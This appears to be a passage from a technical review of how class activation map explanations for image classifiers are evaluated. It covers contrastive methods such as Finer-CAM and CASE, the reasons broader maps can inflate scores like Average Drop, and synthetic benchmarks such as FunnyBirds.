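Finer-CAM subtracts the weights of similar classes only partly:

w_k = w_k^c − γ w_k^d

Here d is a similar class, and γ sets the strength of the comparison. With γ = 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. By default γ is 0.6, and the method averages the results for the three most similar classes before applying ReLU. In the husky example, comparing with "Shih-tzu" at this strength gives weights of 1.2 for fur, 1.2 for the muzzle and 3 for the face markings, so the shared features are dimmer but still visible.

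Finer-CAM needs no photograph of the similar class because it uses only the network's scores for that class. It works with Layer-CAM and Score-CAM as well as Grad-CAM. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when the comparison class was the Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it was the canary, and the back when it was the bananaquit. *DiffCAM* (2025) goes further and lets the user compare an image with all other classes, one class or a chosen set of examples, which may even belong to the same class.

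Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that deletion barely distinguished Finer-CAM from the methods it modifies. They argue that deletion follows only the target class, and that the whole curve says little about a map that highlights small details. They therefore introduced relative drop to capture the contrast that their method targets:

RD = (p_c − p_c*) − (p_d − p_d*)

The asterisk marks the probabilities after removing a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, and d is the most similar class. A higher relative drop is better. Suppose the target starts at 0.70 and the similar class at 0.20. If removing one map's top pixels changes these to 0.40 and 0.45, the relative drop is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. If removing another map's top pixels changes them to 0.35 and 0.10, the relative drop is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The second map's top pixels mattered more to the target, but the map scores lower because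 removing them also reduced the similar class's probability.

The researchers tested linear classifiers built on two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs of birds, cars, aircraft and fish. For Grad-CAM, adding Finer-CAM changed the scores as follows, with relative drop measured after removing 5% of the pixels:

| Dataset | CLIP, deletion (lower is better) | CLIP, relative drop | DINOv2, deletion (lower is better) | DINOv2, relative drop |
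|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.252 → 0.250 | 0.041 → 0.049 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.171 → 0.165 | 0.124 → 0.151 |
| Cars | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.088 → 0.091 | 0.222 → 0.243 |
| Aircraft | 0.039 → 0.039 | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.178 → 0.178 | 0.242 → 0.270 |
| FishVista | 0.037 → 0.039 | 0.177 → 0.193 | 0.132 → 0.135 | 0.206 → 0.224 |

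On FishVista with DINOv2, Finer-CAM made the deletion score slightly worse, from 0.132 to 0.135, but improved relative drop from 0.206 to 0.224. Relative drop after removing 10% of the pixels also improved, from 0.270 to 0.290. Across Grad-CAM, Layer-CAM and Score-CAM on all five datasets with DINOv2, Finer-CAM made deletion worse in 11 of 15 comparisons and improved it in two. It improved relative drop at 5% in 14 of the 15.

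Relative drop is a reasonable test of whether a map finds what separates two similar classes. But Finer-CAM builds its map from nearly the same difference between classes that relative drop measures, so it is expected to score higher. On Birds-525, the size of the gain depended on which class Finer-CAM used for comparison. Grad-CAM's relative drop was 0.174. Finer-CAM raised it to 0.198 when it used the model's second most likely class and to 0.178 with the third, but left it at 0.174 with the fourth. Zhang, Gu and colleagues, who proposed Finer-CAM, call the comparison with the second class "direct optimization" of relative drop.

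Some of Finer-CAM's improvement doesn't depend on the new metric. On Birds-525, increasing the comparison strength γ up to about 0.8 increased the ordinary drop in the target class's confidence after the top 5% of pixels were removed. On CUB-200 with CLIP, Finer-CAM also put more of its map inside the bird's box, raising the energy score from 0.582 to 0.629, though this score measures only localisation.

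Finer-CAM adds little when the target has no similar class. It also failed to improve on Grad-CAM for some images the classifier had mislabelled, where both maps highlighted large areas outside the object.

### Does the map change with the label?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, test whether changing the label changes the map. For each image, they make one map for the model's most likely class and another for its second most likely, then measure how much the top 5% of pixels in each map overlap. A method passes on a network if the median overlap is significantly below 50% in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This cutoff is lenient, because two random selections would overlap by about 5%.

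They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those that it classified correctly. On ImageNet the results were:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Layer-CAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
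| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

All six methods passed on DenseNet at the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active per class on average. When Williamson and colleagues instead used the normalisation layer just before the classifier's final stage, where nearly all feature maps were active, only CASE and Score-CAM passed.

High overlap between the maps for two labels is clearly a fault if the labels refer to different objects, such as a dog and a cat in the same picture. If the labels are two similar breeds, the model may have used the same regions for both, and if so, faithful maps of the two logits should overlap. Low overlap does not prove that the maps are faithful, because a method that produced a random map for each label would also have low overlap.

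CASE, the method that they propose, is designed to reduce this overlap. It finds the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. It then removes from the target's gradient g everything that points in the direction of this average, ḡ:

g⊥ = g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ

This operation is called orthogonal projection. If the top two classes are often confused with each other, each class's map loses much of what it shares with the other, so a low overlap is partly a result of the method itself.

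Projection can also remove too much. In the husky example, with the other two classes as the contrast set, ḡ is proportional to (3, 1.5, 0) for fur, muzzle and face markings. Projection changes the husky's weights from (3, 3, 3) to (−0.6, 1.2, 3), so fur now counts against "husky" although it supports all three classes equally. Adding 10 to every class's fur weight changes no probabilities, but it changes the projected weights to about (−0.2, 1.5, 3). CASE's result therefore still depends partly on the arbitrary shared part of the weights, whereas subtracting the full average would remove that dependence.

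Williamson and colleagues also removed the top 5% of pixels and measured how much the model's confidence in its predicted class fell. On ConvNeXt, the average fall was 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, a difference that was not statistically significant. On VGG, Layer-CAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ did too, but their table shows a smaller fall of 0.102 for Grad-CAM++.

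They explain the VGG result as a trade-off, since the regions that best separate two classes aren't always the ones that most affect confidence. This is plausible, because evidence shared by some classes still counts against all the others. They recommend CASE for showing what separates one plausible class from another, and say ordinary methods may be better when the aim is the largest fall in confidence.

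### Answering both questions with several maps

The same map doesn't have to be used both to locate an object and to choose between its possible labels. Xie and colleagues propose a method called contrastive whole-output explanation, which makes a separate map for each purpose.

One of their images contains a cello and a guitar. ResNet-50's five most likely classes were "cello" (0.839), "acoustic guitar" (0.081), "banjo" (0.036), "violin" (0.021) and "electric guitar" (0.008). Contrasting "cello" with all four alternatives at once would mix two comparisons, because "violin" is an alternative label for the cello, while the other three are labels for the guitar on the left.

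The method therefore runs the classifier on many images, usually the training set, and groups classes that often appear together among the top predictions into "confusion clusters". For the image with the two instruments, this puts "cello" and "violin" in one cluster and the other three labels in another. One set of maps contrasts the clusters, which shows where each instrument is. Within each cluster, further maps contrast each label with the others. The map for "cello" against "violin" highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body, and the map for "violin" against "cello" highlighted the middle of the strings.

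The contrast comes from subtracting one finished map from another and setting negative values to zero. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results and that subtracting the weights worked better, because ReLU has already discarded the negative values from those maps.

To score the maps, Xie and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels and track P(c) × (1 − P(rivals)), where P(rivals) is the combined probability of the other classes in the cluster. This product should fall quickly if the map shows what favours class c over its rivals. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 and maps based on Grad-CAM, the area under the product's curve was 0.00754 for separate maps, 0.00719 for maps that contrasted each class with all the others, and 0.00578 for the two-stage method. As with relative drop, the researchers designed the metric around the contrast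 that their method targets.

Participants also saw an image, two confusing labels and two heatmaps, and matched the heatmaps to the labels. Guessing would be right half the time. Among 60 postgraduate students with computer vision experience, accuracy was 45% with separate maps and 83% with the two-stage maps. Among 60 first-year undergraduates, it was 40% and 75%.

These results confirm that separate maps for similar classes are hard to tell apart, but they are weaker evidence that the contrastive maps show what the model used. In one example, the map for "ambulance" highlighted a red cross and the map for "police van" did not, so a participant could match the maps to the classes using general knowledge about ambulances. Participants could match plausible but unfaithful maps just as well.

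## Why adding shared regions raises the scores

When a CAM method extends its maps to regions that several classes share, its scores often improve. The higher scores can reflect better explanations, because evidence shared by two classes is still evidence against a third. But a broader map can also score higher because it leaves more of the image visible, makes the masked image look more natural, or is brighter.

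### A terrier, a spaniel and a truck

Suppose a classifier chooses between "terrier", "spaniel" and "truck". In one photograph of a terrier, three regions contribute to the logits as follows:

| Region | Terrier | Spaniel | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ear | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Background | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full image | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The full image gives "terrier" a confidence of 0.876. If hiding a region only removes its contributions, the ear alone gives logits of 1, −1 and 0 and a confidence of 0.665, a drop of 24%. The ear and body together give logits of 5, 3 and 0, which bring the confidence back to 0.876 and the drop to zero.

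Adding the body produces this improvement by ruling out the truck. The probability of "truck" is 0.245 with the ear alone and 0.006 with the body added. The body doesn't help distinguish the two dogs, since "terrier" is 7.4 times as likely as "spaniel" with or without it.

Adding the background also leaves the drop at zero. The background supports all three classes equally, so softmax cancels its contribution. Average Drop therefore gives the same perfect score to a map of the dog and a map of the whole photograph.

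### Metric by metric

The other metrics depend on the size of each region. Suppose that the ear fills 10% of the image, the body 40% and the background 50%, and that hiding or dimming part of a region reduces its contributions in proportion. The table shows the values that five maps give to the three regions. Insertion and deletion break ties at random, and IoU compares the area above half the map's maximum with the outline of the dog.

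| Ear | Body | Background | Average Drop | Insertion | Deletion | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 24.0% | 0.789 | 0.477 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 24.0% | 0.711 | 0.499 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.816 | 0.418 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.767 | 0.496 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.659 | 0.659 | 50% |

Average Drop improves when the map adds the body, and improves slightly more when the body is as bright as the ear. It doesn't change when the map adds the background.

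Insertion and deletion scores also improve when the map adds the body, but only if the body ranks below the ear. The ear is small, so each of its pixels matters more than each pixel of the body. A map that makes the two equally bright loses this information and scores worse than the map of the ear alone. Adding the background at full brightness makes both scores worse again. If the body were at 0.75 and the background at 0.5, adding the background would change neither score, because the order of the regions would stay the same.

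No map in the table counts as a success for Increase in Confidence, since none raises the confidence above 0.876. A map can raise the confidence only by hiding evidence against the terrier. Suppose the photograph also contains a strip of road that adds 3 to the logit for "truck", so the confidence on the full image is 0.787. The ear alone still gives 0.665, which is lower, but the ear and body together give 0.876, which counts as a success. Adding the road to the map brings the confidence back to 0.787, so the map no longer succeeds. A broader map therefore gains on this metric if it adds support for the target while still hiding the evidence for other classes.

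Adding the body raises the IoU from 20% to 100% because the body lies inside the dog's outline, and it would do so even if the body contributed nothing to any logit. Adding the body doesn't raise the energy score, because all of the brightness in the map of the ear is already inside the outline.

### Area, natural-looking images and brightness

In this simple model, a region raises the confidence only if it carries evidence. A real network may also react to the black area around the visible part. Suppose that blacking out half of the photograph adds 3 to the logit for "truck", because the network responds to large dark blocks as it does to parts of a vehicle. Showing only the ear and body would then give a confidence of 0.787, a drop of 10%. Revealing the background would remove the black area and bring the drop to zero, so the background would seem useful although it carries no evidence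 about the class.

Showing more of the image also makes the map more likely to include some evidence by chance. If a method adds a random 40% of the image to the ear, it reveals 44% of the body on average. That is nearly enough to rule out the truck, so the drop falls from 24% to about 4.6%, which is most of the improvement that adding the body itself would give.

The last cause is brightness. Suppose one method gives the ear a raw value of 4 and the body 1, while another gives them 4 and 3. After scaling, the body has a value of 0.25 in the first map and 0.75 in the second, and the drops are 10.1% and 1.0%. Both maps rank the regions in the same order, so their insertion and deletion scores are identical. Cai and Abhayaratne's Region-CAM can brighten the rest of an object in this way because it replaces each value with the average of its cluster.

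Real CAM methods show signs of both evidence and brightness. Poppi and colleagues measured complexity, which corresponds to a map's average brightness, along with the other scores. On ResNet-50 the results, in percent, were:

| Method | Average Drop | Complexity | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 22.24 | 48.48 | 17.49 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 43.99 | 53.51 | 14.10 |
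| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 42.05 | 54.16 | 13.33 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 100.00 | 38.72 | 38.06 |

Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM had a much lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM. Their maps were about twice as bright, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it. Both methods also did better on insertion and deletion, which depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, and Score-CAM had a lower drop than Grad-CAM++ with a slightly darker map.

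Fake-CAM scored poorly on both insertion and deletion with ResNet-50, but with VGG-16 its insertion score was 35.70, well above Grad-CAM's 19.56. Nearly all the pixels in Fake-CAM's map have the same value, so this score reflects whatever order the software used to restore them.

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) reports that on two convolutional networks, its method, ADAPT-CAM, had insertion and deletion scores comparable to those of existing methods but a substantially lower Average Drop. Its Average Drop was 16.8% on DenseNet-121 and 19.1% on ResNet-50. Brighter maps would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. On the transformer DINOv2, ADAPT-CAM had the lowest Average Drop, at 7.3%. Attention Rollout came second at 8.8%, even though it combines attention weights across layers without using the target class.

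### Fusion-CAM: combining two maps

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) combined Grad-CAM, which they consider precise but incomplete, with Score-CAM, which covers more of the object, in *Fusion-CAM*. Their method first sets the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM map's values to zero. It then multiplies the image by each map, measures how much the target's score exceeds its score on a black image, and adds the maps together, weighted by these differences. The weights favour maps that keep the model's confidence high under masking, as Average Drop does.

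The final step combines this weighted sum with the Score-CAM map, after weighting each by its own score under masking. If the two maps have values L₁ and L₂ at a pixel, the new value is

F = S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂) / 2, where S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|

Values of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.78, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58. The formula can also be written as

F = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 + |L₁ − L₂| (1 − |L₁ − L₂|) / 2

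For values between 0 and 1, the result is therefore never below the average of the two maps. Pixels where the maps agree exactly get no boost above the average, and the largest boost, 0.125, goes to pixels where the maps differ by 0.5. Dekdegue and colleagues, however, describe the step as strengthening regions where the maps agree.

On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the results in percent were:

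| Method | Average Drop | Increase in Confidence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 61.19 | 18.23 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 64.90 | 21.13 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 32.25 | 65.48 | 17.86 |
| Union-CAM | 16.34 | 38.00 | 65.69 | 21.08 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 |

Fusion-CAM has the best Average Drop, Increase in Confidence and insertion score, but its deletion score is worse than those of Grad-CAM and Group-CAM. Group-CAM is a faster relative of Score-CAM that masks the image with groups of feature maps. Fusion-CAM leads it by 6 points on Average Drop, but by only 0.24 points when deletion is subtracted from insertion. Most of Fusion-CAM's advantage over Group-CAM is therefore on the metrics that a brighter or larger map can improve.

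Fusion-CAM did better on the other datasets. It had the best deletion score on three of the six, including PASCAL VOC, and the best difference between insertion and deletion scores on all six. It probably ranks pixels better than the older methods do on at least some kinds of image.

Dekdegue and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Adding the plain Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps gave an Average Drop of 17.96%, already lower than either map alone. The weights lowered it to 15.26%, and the final step lowered it to 13.25% and raised Increase in Confidence from 38.55% to 42.25%. Each step improved the scores, but total brightness can change at every step, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether the gains come from better evidence or brighter maps.

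In another experiment, they varied how much of the Grad-CAM map the method discards before combining it with Score-CAM. Average Drop was 13.73% when it discarded nothing, 13.25% at 10%, 15.72% at 50% and 19.08% at 90%. The rise at higher thresholds could be due to lost evidence or lost brightness. The small improvement at 10% suggests that a larger map isn't always better. So does the result of replacing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ or XGrad-CAM, which had lower drops on their own but higher drops when combined with Score-CAM.

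Dekdegue and colleagues present fuller coverage as an advantage and show a map that covers a whole black grouse where other methods highlight only the top or bottom. Including the whole bird may be correct. But they don't compare the methods at equal area or add a random region of the same size as a control, so their results can't show how much of the lower Average Drop comes from evidence rather than from covering more of the image.

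### A map from a second final stage

Oh and Noh's method changes the map's weights instead of combining maps. It takes the weights from a second final stage, which makes yes-or-no decisions. The training rule explains why the resulting map can keep regions that similar classes share.

With C classes, the rule gives the correct class a weight of 1 − 1/C and each of the others a weight of 1/C. Suppose there are 200 bird species with equally many photographs, and a feature appears in all the photographs of ten similar species and nowhere else. For one of these species, each of its own photographs is a "yes" example with a weight of 0.995. Each photograph of the other nine is a "no" example with a weight of 0.005, so one photograph from each of the nine adds up to 0.045. Among photographs with the feature, "yes" therefore outweighs "no" by about 22 to 1, even though ten species share it. For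 a feature that appears in every photograph, the two weights are equal. In the terrier example, this kind of training would tend to keep the body and drop the background.

Oh and Noh also set negative weights to zero before adding up the feature maps, whereas ordinary Grad-CAM adds them up first and then sets negative cells to zero. This change can brighten a map by itself. If two features are active on the body with weights of 3 and −2, ordinary Grad-CAM gives the body a value of 1, and Oh and Noh's rule gives it 3. If the ear has a value of 4 under both rules, these are the two maps from the brightness example, with drops of 10.1% and 1.0%.

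Their results can be used to estimate how much removing negative weights matters. ResNet-50 ends with average pooling and one linear layer, so Layer-CAM on its last convolutional layer is equivalent to Grad-CAM with negative weights set to zero. On the bird photographs, Average Drop was 46.4% for Grad-CAM, 43.7% for Layer-CAM and 19.1% for either of them with the new stage. On the car photographs, the figures were 29.5%, 22.6% and 3.7%. Removing negative weights therefore accounts for about 3 of the 27 points of improvement on birds and 7 of the 26 on cars. The rest comes from the new stage, through either better weights or broader and brighter maps.

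Better coverage of the object doesn't clearly explain the rest of the improvement. Oh and Noh write that the new stage "consistently extends heatmaps to cover the full object". For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the share of ImageNet photographs with a correct box rose from 49.0% to 59.4%. But on ResNet-50, where Average Drop had improved most, the share fell from 55.3% to 53.6%. The comparison is loose because the Average Drop tests used different photographs.

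The map explains the new stage, so it can be wrong about the original stage if the two use the features differently. For example, if the original stage distinguished the dogs by the ear but the new stage relies mostly on the body, the map will be broad and misleading about the original decision.

Whether Average Drop would reveal this depends on which output it measures. Oh and Noh describe their metrics using the "target class score", which could come from either stage. Measuring the original stage's probability would at least test whether the map keeps what that stage needs. Measuring the new stage's output would test a different classifier, and the drops could also be small because a sigmoid changes little at high values. For example, if masking halves a logit from 6 to 3, the output only falls from 0.998 to 0.953.

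### Removing shared content instead

Some recent work instead produces narrower maps. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) traces each feature map of a network's last layer back to the pixels by running the network's derivatives in reverse. Small trained corrections rescale the signal between stages so that the combined result resembles the original photograph. This gives one picture per feature map, and most pictures contain the whole scene.

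Shu makes the map for a class by multiplying each picture by its weight for that class and adding the results. For bird photographs and the network ConvNeXt-Base, the pictures with positive weights and those with negative weights each had 42.5% of their energy on the bird. The weighted sum had 72.2% there. Suppose one picture has a value of 3 on the background and 2 on the wing, and another has 3 on the background and 0 on the wing. With weights of 1 and −1, the background cancels and only the wing remains.

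"Shared" has a different meaning here from the one in the terrier example. Shu's method cancels content that appears in many feature maps, whereas a class-shared region supports several classes. The terrier's body could survive the cancellation even though it also supports "spaniel". The results therefore don't directly test whether a map should leave out class-shared regions, but they do show that a broad map can win on overlap and lose on faithfulness metrics. On the bird photographs, the comparison with Score-CAM was:

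| | Score-CAM | Shu's method |
|---|---|---|
| IoU (higher is better) | 0.576 | 0.319 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.544 | 0.888 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.426 | 0.164 |

Score-CAM led clearly on IoU, but its deletion score was about 2.6 times as high. According to Shu, this is because the narrower maps concentrate on the parts that matter to the decision. On photographs of cats and dogs, Score-CAM's lead in IoU was much smaller, at 0.470 against 0.428.

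The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of cancellation from that of resolution. ConvNeXt-Base ends in a 7 × 7 grid, which the CAM methods stretch over the whole image, while Shu's maps have pixel-level detail. Fine, scattered maps can do well on deletion but usually do badly on insertion. Shu's maps also had the best insertion score, 0.762 against 0.628 for the best CAM, so resolution alone probably doesn't explain the result. Scoring the pictures made with only positive weights would give a clearer answer, because they have the same resolution without the cancellation.

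Narrowing a map can also raise a score for poor reasons. In *MetaCAM*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) added up the maps from several methods and kept only the highest-valued pixels, choosing the percentage that gave the best ROAD score. For a fair comparison, they chose a percentage for each individual method in the same way, and most methods scored best with only the top 10% to 30% of pixels kept. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, with "cat" as the target, the combined map scored 0.295. Adding a map of random values raised this to 0.314, and adding a map that highlighted the dog raised it to 0.393.

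Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the bad maps made the method keep fewer pixels, and only those on which the good maps agreed most. That is possible, since the best percentage of pixels to keep fell from 19% to 15% with the random map and to 10% with the map of the dog. But they calculate ROAD's removal percentages within the pixels that the map keeps, so changing the map's size also changes the test. Removing "20%" from a map that keeps 10% of the image would remove only 2% of the image. The result comes from one photograph, but it shows that a method can improve its score by adding a map that contains no information about the model.

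### Controls that would separate the causes

Several papers have used controls that could help explain why a broader map scores better. The controls below that don't name a paper are suggestions based on the terrier example.

**Equal area or brightness.** *Integrated Grad-CAM* uses its 15% rule for masked images and makes a similar adjustment for overlap. It takes the map's top pixels, as many as there are pixels in the object, and counts how many lie inside the object's outline. *CAMERAS* (2021) instead uses a density score, which improves when a map keeps the model's confidence high with fewer highlighted pixels.

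*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) normalises maps of faces so that highlighting a large area gives no advantage. It also darkens the highlighted parts instead of keeping them, so a larger drop is better. Without the normalisation, this test would also favour broad maps. In the terrier example, hiding the ear causes a 43% drop, and hiding the ear and body causes a 62% drop.

Requiring equal brightness can also be too strict. If the ear and body together are limited to the total brightness the ear had alone, each gets a value of 0.2. The drop is then 44%, compared with 24% for the ear alone, even though the body is real evidence. This control can show that a map's advantage depends on its brightness, but not that the added region was irrelevant.

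A researcher could add a random region to the old map, as large as the one the new method added, and compare the result with the new method's map. For the terrier, adding the random region gives a drop of 4.6%, and adding the body gives a drop of zero. Only the difference between these drops is a sign that the method chose the right region. The random region should also have a similar shape, because shape alone had a large effect in Song and colleagues' ROAR tests.

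A brightened or blurred copy of the old map can serve as a control. If a Grad-CAM map brightened to match the new map's total brightness gets the same Average Drop, that score gives no evidence that the new method adds anything beyond brightness. Domeniconi and colleagues ran a similar control by brightening a map without changing the ranking of its pixels, although they measured ROAD and ARCC instead of Average Drop. Song and colleagues' blurred maps are a similar control for ROAR and ROAD. A blurred Grad-CAM map would be a useful comparison for Fusion-CAM, because blurring also extends a map into neighbouring regions, but without using the model.

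The size of a broad map's advantage may depend on what fills the hidden part of the image. If the advantage shrinks when blur or noisy linear imputation replaces the black area, some of it probably came from making the image look more natural. If the advantage stays the same, the evidence in the added regions is a more likely cause.

Adding the terrier's body, which only similar classes share, to the ear lowers the drop to zero, while adding the background, which all classes share, leaves it at 24%. In a real network, a researcher could add equally large regions of each kind. If both improved the score equally, that would suggest that area or a more natural image is responsible. Existing methods could help find the regions, since Kim, Han and Kwak subtract the average over all classes and Zhang, Gu and colleagues subtract only similar classes.

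*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searched for the smallest set of pixels that let a transformer recognise a given class. For a photograph of a sundae, the model gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. When only the target class was changed, the search selected the white scoop for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle for "chocolate sauce". The masks clearly depended on the class, but this is a single image with two different things to find. Williamson and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind, measuring how much the maps for a model's top two classes overlapped.

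The same control applies to the scores. The map of the terrier's ear and body has an Average Drop of zero for "terrier", but also for "spaniel" and "truck", because it restores all three probabilities to their values on the full image. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show which class the map was meant to explain.

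## Testing the metrics where the right answer is known

To test a metric, researchers check whether the best maps get the best scores, which requires already knowing how good each map is. They can't know this for ordinary photographs, so they build artificial cases in which they know, at least approximately, what the network used.

### When a mask can serve as the answer

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the network's output. A faithful map shows the features that influence the output. If a network is trained to name triangles and circles pasted onto random backgrounds, a mask of the shape shows only the features that determine the label, so it may differ from a faithful map.

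The mask is a correct map only if nothing outside the shape helps to predict the class and the network uses the whole shape. Researchers can control the backgrounds when they make the images, but high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the whole shape. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to be evidence for the label. Their network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left out the centre and received a lower score as a result.

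Part of an object can lower the probability of the object's own class. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when a feature raises the logits of competing classes more than the target's. If the map is meant to explain the probability, a mask with the same positive value all over the object would be wrong about such a part.

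### Six shapes on Where's Waldo pages

Domeniconi and colleagues at the University of Bologna built a dataset of this kind to compare metrics. Its six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty. They gave each shape a random colour, rotation, size and position, and placed it on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. They made some shapes very small to challenge methods that produce blob-like maps.

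All six classes used the same distribution of backgrounds, so they gave no clue to the label. The test images had different backgrounds from the training images. ResNet-18, VGG-11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny all reached about 99% accuracy on the test images, which is good evidence that they relied on the shapes.

The researchers then made maps with ten methods. Five were CAM methods: Grad-CAM++, Layer-CAM, Score-CAM, ShapleyCAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The others were LIME, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. They compared each map L with the shape's mask G by cosine similarity:

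sim(L, G) = (L · G) / (‖L‖ ‖G‖)

A map that matches the mask exactly scores 1. A map that is 1 on the shape and on a surrounding area three times as large, and 0 elsewhere, scores 0.5. A uniform map scores 0.1 when the shape fills 1% of the image.

Finally, they measured how closely each metric's scores correlated with this similarity. Average Drop had the lowest correlation of all the metrics. The highest belonged to ARCC, the composite score that they proposed:

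ARCC = 3 / [1 / Coherency + 1 / (1 − Complexity) + 1 / ROAD]

ARCC is ADCC with ROAD in place of the Average Drop term. In the earlier example, HalfCAM had a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and an ADCC of 0.73. If its ROAD score were 0.02, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06.

The formula fails when ROAD is negative, which happens if the pixels a map ranks lowest matter more than those it ranks highest. With a ROAD score of −0.4 and the same coherency and complexity, ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 − 2.5) = 6, although a perfect map should score 1. Software that computes ARCC therefore needs a rule for negative ROAD scores, which the published definition doesn't give.

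The researchers repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds built by another group. Average Drop again had the lowest correlation, but ARCC and ROAD were tied once the variation between networks was taken into account. The paper plots the correlations without listing their values.

The shape test is a limited check on ARCC, partly because it assumes that the networks used the whole shape. A network might instead recognise a triangle by its corners. If the corners make up a tenth of the triangle's area, a map that correctly highlights only the corners scores 0.32, while one that wrongly highlights the whole triangle scores 1. Similarly, a network may tell an empty circle from a filled one by looking at the inside. If the mask covers only the outline, a map that correctly highlights the inside also scores lower.

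The small shapes may have favoured ARCC. Its complexity term penalises bright maps, and a bright map of a tiny shape usually has a low cosine similarity to the mask. ARCC would therefore tend to agree with cosine similarity even if it could not detect what the network used. When the evidence fills half the image, the same term penalises correct maps, which may be why ARCC's lead over ROAD disappeared on FunnyBirds.

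The CAMs also came from the end of each network's shallowest stage, while most papers use the last convolutional layer. Shallow maps are sharper but noisier. The study therefore doesn't show whether ARCC can correctly rank the CAMs people normally use.

The same researchers designed ARCC and the shape test, so FunnyBirds is the more independent check. ARCC had no clear advantage over ROAD on FunnyBirds. Average Drop's poor result is more convincing because it appeared on both datasets. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes and suggest adding more kinds of objects, more complex backgrounds and objects that partly hide each other.

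### FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured what a network used instead of assuming it. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which can form 2,592 different birds. They randomly chose 50 combinations as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints.

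Because a computer draws the birds, it can draw the same bird without its beak and show the background behind it. The beak's importance is how much the target's logit falls when the beak is removed. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from birds in half of the training set, and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct label. A bird without a beak therefore resembled images the network was trained on, unlike a photograph with a black patch.

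This method doesn't require an accurate classifier, since it measures what the network actually does. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended it to silhouettes, tables and time series, including a time-series classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63.

FunnyBirds scores a map on three properties, each from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** tests whether the parts that the map marks as important are enough for the prediction and necessary for it, and penalises marking unimportant parts.
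- **Correctness** is the rank correlation between each part's total value in the map and its measured importance, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation.
- **Contrastivity** tests whether the map changes appropriately when the target class changes.

Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
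| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Of the six methods that Hesse and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM had the highest mean on VGG-16 but came third on ResNet-50, where its correctness of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1. No method on any network had a correctness above 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods often find the important areas but don't reliably show how important each one is.

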